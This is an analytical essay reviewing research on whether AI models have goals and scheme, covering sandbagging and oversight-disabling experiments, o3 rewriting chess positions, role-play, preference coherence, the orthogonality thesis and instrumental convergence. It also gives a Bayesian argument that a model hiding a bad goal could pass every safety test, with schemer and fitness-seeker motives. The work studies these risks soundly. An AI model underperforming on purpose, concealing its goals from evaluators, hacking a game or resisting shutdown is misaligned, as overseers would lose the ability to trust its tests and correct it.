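*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on whether AI models are "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language and delighted her trainers by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But she may have been naming the water and the bird separately, and nobody had worked out how often such apt pairs would occur by chance.

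Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first believed that apes could learn language, and he raised a chimpanzee called Nim. He then recorded Nim's sessions, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make signs that suited the occasion. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace suggested that the apes had simply learned to keep signing until they got food. Funding for ape language research collapsed after he published.

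Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, find similar faults in the research on scheming, much of which relies on anecdotes. In a well-known example, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model could not.

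They also object to wording that goes beyond the findings. One team showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance, and the team concluded that models often know when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues reply that an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Recognising that someone else's transcript comes from a test is a different ability from recognising that one is being tested.

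Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that models cannot scheme. They want experiments with proper controls because they take the danger seriously.

### A plainer account of sandbagging

They offer a plainer explanation of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. In one study, researchers told models to give a wrong answer whenever the right one might provide dangerous information. The models did so, although they answered correctly under other instructions. The researchers warned governments and developers that sandbagging threatened the trustworthiness of tests. But we would also expect this result if models tend to follow instructions, which is much less alarming.

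A second experiment looks more like scheming. The researchers told a model that its goal was to advance human progress through mathematics research, and that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the test questions right. The model did worse than it did without this warning, and wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to underperform. One explanation is that it wanted to be deployed and deceived its testers so that it would be. Another is that the prompt supplied an aim and an obstacle, and the model worked out what they required. Researchers could compare these explanations by keeping the warning and removing the stated goal. A model that was only following the prompt would then have no reason to underperform.

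In the plainer explanation, the model still has a goal, since it got answers wrong in order to do what the prompt asked, but that goal came from the prompt rather than from the model. Summerfield and colleagues think this matters because people can tell a compliant model what to do. That is less reassuring when the model also reads web pages and emails, because the people who write them can give it instructions too.

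A menacing story can also make an ordinary result look sinister. In several experiments, a model has one goal, comes across hints of a conflicting one, and sometimes takes a drastic step such as disabling an oversight mechanism. Summerfield and colleagues propose testing the same conflict with a harmless subject, where a model is told to recommend dessert A and then learns that dessert B is better. If it wavers just as often, the original result was about contradictory instructions and had little to do with oversight. Much of the dispute over tests of whether models resist shutdown is also about whether contradictory instructions explain the results.

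Sometimes the plainer explanation fails. One study of models playing chess against the program Stockfish counted unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it could also have been playing badly. But OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the stored position of the pieces in 74% of games, which bad play would not explain. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the claim of hacking seems warranted for o3.

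### Playing a part

Another reason for doubt is that a model can play almost any character. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain this with the game of 20 questions. Someone asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot makes each answer consistent with its earlier ones without having chosen an object, so many objects remain possible at every stage. If we reran the last turn, when it reveals the object, it might name a different one that fitted its answers equally well.

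Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of the characters a chatbot plays. The text so far is compatible with many characters, and the model never settles on one. Suppose a conversation fits both a loyal assistant and a disloyal one that has not yet had a chance to act disloyally. There may be no fact about which of them produced the last reply, just as there may be none about which object the chatbot had in mind. The coin agent's goal was underdetermined in a more ordinary way, because its network already settled how it would move in new levels and observers just didn't know.

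The analogy fits current models less well than it fitted chatbots in 2023. A model that reasons in writing can write down an object before the first question, which commits it to that object for as long as it can read the note. It could commit itself to a plan in the same way.

Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor. An actor may lock up dissidents or betray his friends on stage, but we can't infer from this what he wants or how he behaves at home. One reply is that the character's goals do predict what happens on stage. A model that can send emails and run commands may do real harm while playing a character, whatever its own goals are.

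Under Dennett's test, the character the model plays has goals for as long as those goals predict what the character does. We can compare an actor's performance with his life outside the theatre, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a model. An investigator therefore needs to know how long the model plays a character and what makes it stop.

### Why a dog is easier to understand

The Google DeepMind paper *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* takes roughly Dennett's view of beliefs and goals, but still finds them much harder to attribute to language models than to animals. One reason is that models have no equivalent of hunger or fear to start from. Saying that a model's basic drive is to reduce its training loss (the measure of error that training minimises) is like saying that an animal's goal is to spread its genes, which is not something animals think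 about.

Another reason is that a model's beliefs are far less stable than an animal's. If a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays, it may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. To find out which, the owner can look sceptical and see whether the dog changes its tactics. This test works because the dog's other beliefs and its desire to play outside stay the same. With a language model, a prompt that changes one belief may also change others, or the model may respond to it by playing a role.

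The researchers found examples of both. MASK, a test of honesty, has models play roles such as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but surrounded its answer with descriptions of its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. A character's lie in a story probably doesn't deceive anyone. When the researchers asked Gemini who would most likely write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, a guess it rarely made about prompts from real applications. Telling it to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity.

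They then told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. This time it gave up the claim only when given convincing evidence to the contrary or prompts that came close to a jailbreak. The researchers concluded that the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself. An instruction to be someone else can therefore produce either an act or a sincere mistake, and the reply may not show which. The researchers acknowledge that even the evidence about MASK is uncertain, because asking a model whether a scene is realistic may itself make it suspicious.

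### Speaking without intending

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) defends the strongest form of the position. It begins with an example of human speech. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a cricket bat, and everyone else assumes she means a cricket bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so what she said depends on what she intended.

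They argue that language models have no such intentions. A model receives text as numbered tokens, and "bat" has the same number whether it means the animal or the cricket bat. The model is trained to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. A person giving directions from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University draws on beliefs about the subway, whereas a model only calculates which tokens are likely to come next.

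This description leaves out most of what happens inside the model. Both uses of "bat" enter the model as the same number, but each layer combines it with information from the surrounding words, so the two uses soon have different activations. Claude Haiku 3.5 relied on an intermediate step of this kind, the feature for Texas, to name a state capital, and a model might well use similar steps to give directions. It is also a mistake to infer that a model intends to predict tokens because training rewarded prediction, since the same reasoning would wrongly imply that the coin agent wanted coins.

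Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the other half of the argument. On their account, a chatbot's sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning even if the chatbot has no mind or intentions. They discuss a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. We can call these statements false only because the words have their usual meanings.

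If Stone and Stojnić are right, a model's statement that it wants to be deployed could be meaningful but false, because the model could make it while wanting nothing. Fluent talk about goals is therefore weak evidence that a model has them, and people can deny that models have goals without claiming that the talk is meaningless.

### Errors that point in no direction

If a model did have a stable goal that its developers had not intended, we would expect its failures to have a direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this with a standard way of dividing up errors:

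error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. The measure called error-incoherence is variance divided by error.

Suppose three people play darts, and only the distance to the left or right of the target counts. The first player's darts always land 2 cm to the right. Her average squared error is 4, all of it from bias, so her incoherence is 0. The second player's darts land 2 cm to the left or right equally often. His average squared error is also 4, but his average position is exactly on target, so his incoherence is 1. The third player's darts alternate between 1 cm and 3 cm to the right. Her squared bias is 4 and her variance is 1, for an average squared error of 5, so her incoherence is 0.2.

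Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family repeatedly on each task, usually at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because they reason longer about harder questions, but it was also true within a single question, where longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones and about equally accurate.

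Larger models were not reliably more coherent. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seem to have learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

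This is good evidence against a persistent wrong goal in these tasks, but not evidence that the models lack goals. The second darts player is aiming at the target but is not very good. Similarly, a model with the goal of answering correctly would have high incoherence if it sometimes lost track of what it was doing.

The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe training had rewarded those answers. They warn that when training rewards something other than what developers intended, bias may dominate as models improve. The coin agent's errors were consistent in this way.

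### Preferences that fit together

The best evidence for stable goals comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers put each question in both orders. They then assigned each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that

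P(model prefers x to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If x and y have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

If a model had no preferences and chose at random between each pair of outcomes, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern requires. They valued some situations by how likely these were to lead to a good outcome, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from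 a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

It is hard to see how a model with nothing like preferences could do all this. Still, the ranking might summarize what people write about good and bad outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more similar as the models get larger, and they suspect shared training data is the cause. But they argue that a ranking with this much structure is more than a collection of biases, because a model can use it to make decisions.

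Their most quoted result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This is less clear than it sounds, because the model has to compare two states of the world without being told that whoever is missing from the chosen option will die. When the question includes that information, GPT-4o's exchange rates move much closer to one for one.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect anything else a model does. They first confirmed that the preferences were coherent in seven newer models, where the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. Each task was part of a competition, and if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either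 the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other models, which did not know what was at stake, judged which piece was better.

Work that models did for an outcome they preferred won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. None of the seven models showed a reliable effect of preference on any of the four tasks. The models could have done better, because simply telling them to try hard raised their win rate to 76.8%.

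Another of Zhou and Ackerman's results counts against one possible explanation, that the models did not believe in the sponsor. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the models did worse work than when nothing was at stake, and their work won only 40.5% of comparisons. So the consequences described in a prompt can affect how well a model works, though the model may only be reacting to harmful language as it was trained to. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused. A model's ranking seems to predict what it will recommend or reject better than it predicts how hard the model will try.

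### Who answers for the machine

In 2026, models from several companies broke into outside systems during tests, and much of the discussion was about what the models had wanted. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, objects to the belief that Dennett's intentional stance provides the only explanation worth having, a belief he considers common in the AI industry. He still finds the stance useful and uses it himself. An explanation from the design stance would cover what the companies built the system to do and what they allowed it to reach. He argues that leaving this out shifts responsibility from a company's decisions to its machine and encourages governments to regulate the product instead of the company.

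The people Salvaggio criticises often say that developers grow these systems rather than build them, so nobody can predict from the design what they will do. The coin agent partly supports this claim, since it did not do what its designers rewarded. But the designers had decided where to put the coin in training, and that decision explains the failure even though they did not foresee it. Salvaggio doesn't think the design stance is enough either. A program whose text runs commands has acted in the world, whether or not it intended anything.

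In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) base a legal proposal on a similar view. Liability in copyright, criminal law and free speech often depends on what someone intended. If AI programs do not have intentions as people do, a company might escape liability by using a program to do what would be unlawful for an employee. Ayres and Balkin would therefore hold the people and companies behind the program to objective standards of conduct, which apply regardless of what the actor intended. For copyright, they suggest asking whether a company has done enough to reduce the risk of infringement, so that courts need not examine every output.

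This proposal would work even if models do have goals, because a court could apply it without finding out what those goals are. But courts and regulators would still need to know how a model is likely to behave. If a model's faults are random, the company that releases it may be able to catch most of them by checking the model's work several times, but a model with a persistent wrong goal could fail every check in the same way.

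In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law should keep using the concept of intention. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and formed their own strategies, and they propose a list of factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. A court would make that decision for a particular legal purpose, such as determining whether a chatbot's provider is liable for a user's death, without having to recognise the system as a person.

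## Whether the orthogonality thesis makes goals unrecoverable

A court that treats an AI system's conduct as intentional still has to work out what the system intended. This would be easier if a system's level of intelligence were evidence of its goals. The orthogonality thesis is the best-known reason to doubt that it is. The thesis can also seem to suggest that nobody can find out which goal a highly capable system has, because it could have almost any.

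### What the thesis claims

The standard form of the thesis comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...", so "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. On this view, a system could be very intelligent and use that skill only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

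This definition of intelligence is narrower than the everyday one. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains normally, except for those on future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner, which is all the thesis requires. The thesis could hold even if there are objective facts about what is worth wanting, as long as someone can plan well without responding to them.

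Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, accepts that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent that wanted above all to be less efficient would not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal took five planets' worth of material to write down could not function. His narrower version is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, as long as those goals are not impossibly complex and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. For agents that people could build, he argues only that high intelligence constrains their possible goals very little.

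The strong form comes from Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well as we could for the money, with no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips, and it would not need to be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself.

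### Possible and probable

All these versions concern what can exist. Yudkowsky states that the thesis requires at least one possible agent with a given goal, and that it implies nothing about what researchers will want to build. Bostrom adds that a combination of intelligence and goal can be possible without being easy to produce.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and people do not pick AI systems at random from those combinations. The word "orthogonal" suggests that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, and picturing them as the axes of a graph suggests that we will get a system from a random point on it. If that were so, we should expect to miss the very small share of goals that are good for people. But a combination can be possible without being likely. Similarly, a grammatical letter can be about almost anything, yet a letter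 from a bank is very probably about money.

Armstrong's arguments are mostly against a necessary connection between intelligence and particular goals. If someone could build a superintelligent adviser that answered questions accurately, someone else could connect it to an ordinary AI with any goal. That AI would ask the adviser what each possible action would lead to and pick the one that best served its goal. Or suppose a system's builders had immoral goals and knew that greater intelligence tended to improve a system's morals. They would do everything they could to prevent this, and it is hard to believe they would always fail.

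These are good reasons to think a very intelligent system could have a terrible goal, but they don't establish whether, among the systems people build, the more intelligent ones tend to have better goals. Bostrom does make a claim of that sort when he writes that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That claim depends on how people build AI, and it looks less obvious for systems trained on human writing than it did in 2012.

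### From "any goal" to "no way of knowing"

Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky do not conclude that a system's goals are unrecoverable. Bostrom denies that the thesis makes an agent's behaviour impossible to predict. Armstrong concludes that, since there are no shortcuts, we have to find out a system's goals directly, which assumes that we can. He also uses an informal behavioural test, which counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, if an agent ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

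Still, one can argue from the thesis that a model's goals are unrecoverable. A very capable system could have more or less any goal, and whatever its goal, it could produce any behaviour we are likely to see. We therefore can't infer its goal from its capability or its behaviour.

To see how much of this argument the thesis supports, we can add capability to the version of Bayes' rule that Langosco and colleagues applied to goals. For a candidate goal G, observed behaviour B and capability C,

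P(G | B, C) ∝ P(B | G, C) × P(G | C).

The last term is now the probability that a system this capable has the goal, before we look at what it does.

The orthogonality thesis bears only on P(G | C), the probability that a system has goals G given its capability C. If the thesis is true, high capability does not rule out bad goals, so we can't infer that a system means well from the fact that it is very capable. On a stronger, probabilistic reading, capability tells us nothing about goals, but we can still use the system's behaviour as evidence. The wide range of possible goals doesn't prevent this, just as the top card of a shuffled pack could be any of 52 and we can still identify it by turning it over.

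The argument's second step, that a system with any goal could produce the same behaviour, is about P(B | G, C) and needs separate support. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem provides some, because it shows that a suitable planner can make any goal fit any behaviour. But the theorem applies equally to stupid and clever agents, so if capability creates a further problem, it must be because capable systems with different goals tend to behave alike.

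### What a perfect record is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a bad goal and a 90% chance that it has a good one. The model passes all 100 of its safety tests. A model with a good goal still makes occasional mistakes, so suppose its chance of passing each test is 0.99. Its chance of passing all 100 is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366.

If a model with a bad goal is clumsy and passes each test with probability 0.9, its chance of a perfect record is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027. The probability that the developer's model has a bad goal falls to

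(0.1 × 0.000027) / (0.1 × 0.000027 + 0.9 × 0.366) ≈ 0.000008,

which is about 8 in a million. But if a model with a bad goal would recognise every test and always pass, the result is

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.366) ≈ 0.23.

The perfect record has raised the probability of a bad goal from 10% to 23%, because a concealer is more likely than a well-meaning model to make no mistakes. After 500 passes in a row, the probability would be 94%. A more careful concealer would sometimes fail on purpose. If it failed exactly as often as a well-meaning model, the probability would stay at 10% after any number of tests.

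The developer's starting point matters much less in the first case than in the others:

| A model with a bad goal passes each test with probability | Bad goal after 100 passes, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 in a million | 73 in a million | about 650 in a million |
| 0.99, like a well-meaning model | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 23% | 73% | 96% |

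If bad models are clumsy, someone who began 90% sure that the model was bad would end up giving that less than a one-in-a-thousand chance. What the orthogonality thesis implies about P(G | C) hardly matters when the tests can distinguish good models from bad ones, but the developer has little else to rely on when they can't.

A developer will rarely know whether a bad model would hide its goal. If the initial 10% chance of a bad goal is split evenly between a clumsy bad model and a perfect concealer, a hundred passed tests leave a 13% chance of a bad goal, nearly all of it from the concealer. The tests have almost ruled out the clumsy model, and more tests of the same kind would provide no further reassurance.

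The figures also depend on the tests being independent. A clumsy model that gets past one trick question will probably get past 99 close copies of it, so a real set of tests usually provides less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

A model with a bad goal moves down the table as it becomes more capable, because it gets better at working out what its observers want to see. This happens only if the model has a motive to hide its goal as well as the ability.

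### Why different goals can look alike

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably adopt them. His examples are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. A system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi, for instance, has a reason to avoid being switched off or given a new goal, because either change would stop it from calculating more digits.

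Convergence lets us predict some of a system's behaviour without knowing its goal, but for the same reason that behaviour is poor evidence of what the goal is. If a sand-counter, a pi-calculator and a philanthropist would each buy more computers with probability 0.9, seeing a system buy computers doesn't change the relative odds that it is any one of the three. Even a modest goal can lead a system to acquire a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and, having made them, keeps acquiring resources so that it can keep checking the count.

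The convergence is only partial. An agent that can rely on expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. He also stresses that we can't predict the particular actions an agent will take to pursue a convergent aim. Agents with different goals behave differently again when they use what they have acquired. Running a program that only calculates pi is much better evidence of an agent's goal than buying the computer.

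If developers retrain models whose goals they dislike, a model that wants to keep its goal has a reason to hide it and put off this revealing stage. Yudkowsky says a paperclip maximiser could assess strategies as well as we can, including pretending to be nice "for now". In Bostrom's version, an agent that cares only about pi may promote human welfare while that is the best way to get more digits, then turn on people when it expects to get more by destroying them. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's paperclip example, someone who wants the money and someone who wants the paperclips will build the same factories while the aliens keep paying, but only the second has any reason to continue when the payments stop.

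This reasoning doesn't apply to every goal. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. A model whose only goal is to finish its current task gains little by protecting that goal from next month's retraining. To conceal its goals, a model must also be able to tell when it is being observed. OpenAI reports that some models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

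The obstacle to inferring a capable system's goal is that the system may have reasons to behave as if it had a different one. This obstacle would be just as great if the orthogonality thesis were false and only two final goals were possible, one good and one bad.

### Where a prior could come from

When behaviour can't distinguish between goals, an investigator has to rely more on P(G | C) and on whatever else is known about the system. Bostrom gives three grounds for predicting the goals of a superintelligence. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they meant to give it, so we can learn about that goal from who they are and what they want. If it is copied from a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Even if we know nothing of its final goal, we may be able to infer some of its intermediate goals, because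 they would be useful for a wide range of final goals.

Present-day language models fit the first two grounds badly. Developers do not write a goal into them, and although the models learn from human writing, they are not copies of anyone. Developers do have a record of the training, which can be evidence that some goals are more likely than others, though the coin agent showed that it's a mistake to infer a goal directly from that record. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* tries to judge which goals are more likely for an imagined future model. Its candidates include scoring highly on the training metric, goals that merely correlated with a high score during training, and things that are useful for many purposes, such as knowledge and power.

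*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that we should expect a model to have motives that produce behaviour fit to survive training. This principle can narrow a list of candidate goals because it excludes many that the orthogonality thesis allows. For example, a model that wanted to fail every task would not survive training if it acted on that goal.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) sorts the motives most likely to survive training into three families. A fitness-seeker wants developers to select it for use, or something close to that, such as a high reward on the current task. A schemer seeks selection as a means to some further outcome it could bring about once deployed. A kludge is a collection of narrower motives that together happen to do well. All three can behave almost perfectly in training, so we can't tell from that behaviour which one we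 have.

Redwood Research therefore turns to simplicity. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal that applies everywhere, so training may strengthen it more often than any narrow habit. But a schemer also needs to reason that it should seek reward only while this serves its long-term goal. It never has reason to stop seeking reward during training, so this reasoning might fade and leave a fitness-seeker. This is a reasonable but modest argument for putting more weight on fitness-seeking, since nobody knows how much an unused line of reasoning burdens a network. Redwood Research calls the outcome far from certain and notes that some training techniques could help well-meaning motives score almost as well.

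These differences become important after training because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out, almost identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. Redwood Research expects some motives to be easier to spot than others. Suppose developers put a model in an isolated container and honestly offer it full control of its own training. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers may then not release it, whereas a model that wants to be released should decline. But the first model may not believe the offer, and training it to pass this test may simply teach it to distrust the developers.

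Training against warning signs also changes the calculation in the table. It removes clumsy models and leaves any that conceal their goals, so a clean result is weaker evidence after this training than before it. Redwood Research suggests keeping some good tests out of training for this reason, but a developer who is falling behind competitors may be reluctant to keep finding problems.

Other researchers are trying to measure how training favours one motive over another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a formal framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* similarly finds,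 in a toy model, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

Variety might have this effect because it gives narrow habits fewer chances to be reinforced. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 rounds of training. If every round uses the same kind of task, a habit that works only on that kind of task can be reinforced 1,000 times. If the rounds are split equally among 100 kinds of task, each such habit can be reinforced only ten times, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards can still be reinforced 1,000 times.

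A model's tendencies before reinforcement learning also matter. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which training amplifies tendencies that are already stronger at the start. This is one reason conclusions about one model may not hold for another. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found signs that reward-seeking grew during the training of an OpenAI model, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce this increase in the open model Olmo 3.

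Training history is therefore most useful for narrowing down the goals a model might have. It gives a developer better grounds for a starting figure like the 10% in the example, but it can't replace evidence about the particular model. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also acknowledges a large omission, that capable systems may think about their goals and change them.

### If intelligence did improve goals

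Some philosophers would expect such thinking to improve a system's goals. Socrates argued that nobody does wrong knowingly, and Kant grounded moral agency in reason. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe a modern version in which moral truths are facts that a more intelligent agent is more likely to discover, and anyone aware of a moral reason is to some extent moved by it. Alan Gewirth argued that an agent that claims freedom and well-being for itself must, to be consistent, respect other agents' rights to them.

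The second step is harder to defend. Bostrom replies that even if fully grasping moral facts always motivates an agent, an excellent planner might lack what it takes to grasp them fully. Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximiser could predict exactly what people would say about right and wrong without ever asking what it ought to do, because what people would say is a question of fact. A moral realist can answer that such a system doesn't really understand morality. That may be true, but we would still need a reason to think this makes it worse at achieving its goals.

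Armstrong quotes someone who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The question is a little unfair, since a chess computer reasons only about chess. Müller and Cannon (2022) make a better version of the complaint in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They argue that the standard case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass us and escape our control relies on general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on their goals. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for the narrower skill of finding means to given ends. A system with general intelligence might question its goal, and one with only the narrower skill might not surpass us in every respect.

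Yudkowsky responds to broad definitions of intelligence by saying that a powerful enough planner is dangerous whatever we call it. He seems right about the danger. But Müller and Cannon's distinction is still useful for inferring goals, because C may stand for two different abilities, planning well and reconsidering what the plan is for, and evidence that a model has the first is not evidence that it has the second.

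If the moral realists were right, P(G | C) would concentrate on good goals as C increased, and we could infer a sufficiently intelligent system's terminal goal without observing its behaviour. We would still have to infer the intent behind a particular action, since a system with good values might refuse a request for any of several reasons. We would also need to know how much intelligence was enough, because a very capable system that did something that seemed wrong to us might not have reached that level, or might understand morality better than we do.

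*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay that draws on the philosopher Nick Land, makes a different criticism. It denies that a system which reflects, improves itself and competes with others would stay attached to a trivial goal left over from its training, though it accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. A goal depends on concepts, and intelligence changes those concepts. As a paperclip maximiser's understanding of physics developed, it would have to keep translating "paperclip" into its new terms, a burden that rivals who valued intelligence for its own sake would not have. The essay argues that, over time, selection turns useful means into ends, above all intelligence, which improves all the other means.

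Translation seems to be only a small disadvantage, because a paperclip maximiser could do all the science it needed as a means to paperclips. The essay grants this, but replies that a small disadvantage can still decide which systems last. It takes more seriously the possibility that one system could win early and shut down its competitors before selection had time to work. One reader objected that ants do extremely well without much intelligence, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying agents might beat a few brilliant ones. The essay does list results that would count against its argument, such as capable models keeping their literal training targets through large changes in how they understand the world.

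If the essay is right, we could predict that the systems that survive will have more intelligence as their terminal goal. Their behaviour would be weak evidence for this, since instrumental convergence implies that systems with most other goals would seek intelligence too. The prediction also wouldn't apply to today's models, which survive by satisfying developers and have not been through a long competition among self-improving systems.

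### What people infer from intelligence

Most people seem to infer good intentions from intelligence. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants in all. In one, participants read about either a man called Tom, who took a pill, or a system called OmegaAI, which was improved by an advance in machine learning. Both went from very low to superhuman intelligence. Participants rated both as more moral afterwards, and the increase was larger for the AI.

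Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harming them. They did this because people might have meant only that a more intelligent system would know more about morality, which is reasonable to expect. They also told participants to treat intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has, which is close to Bostrom's definition. When intelligence increased, ratings of the AI's moral competence rose by about 2.5 points on a seven-point scale. Ratings of its moral motivation also rose, by about 1.75 points, compared with 0.84 for Tom.

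Part of the increase may have come from people crediting the improved machine with having motives at all, rather than good ones, since a machine of very low intelligence hardly seems able to care about anything. That explanation fits less well with the last study, in which participants directly judged how the change in intelligence would affect each trait. On average, they still expected the AI to become more motivated to act morally.

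In the last study, participants expected greater intelligence to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. In the other studies, the effect on perceived danger varied. Participants who expected the AI's moral motivation to improve more also tended to expect its trustworthiness to rise more and its danger to rise less. A mistaken belief about motives could therefore lead people to trust a system too much.

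Inferring good values from intelligence may be a roughly accurate rule of thumb for models now in use. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree better with human moral judgements, but they attribute this to developers' work on safety training. Someone who attributes it to intelligence will misjudge a capable model that never had such training, or an open model from which somebody has removed it.

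## Whether experiments can separate motives that produce the same behaviour

A model may aim to do what its developers intend, or only to satisfy its grader, meaning whatever scores or checks its work, such as a reward model in training or a monitor after release. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both kinds of model will behave the same way, so more observations under those conditions won't distinguish them. But if we could convince both models that the grader now rewards something the developers dislike, only the one that aims to satisfy the grader would have a reason to change its behaviour.

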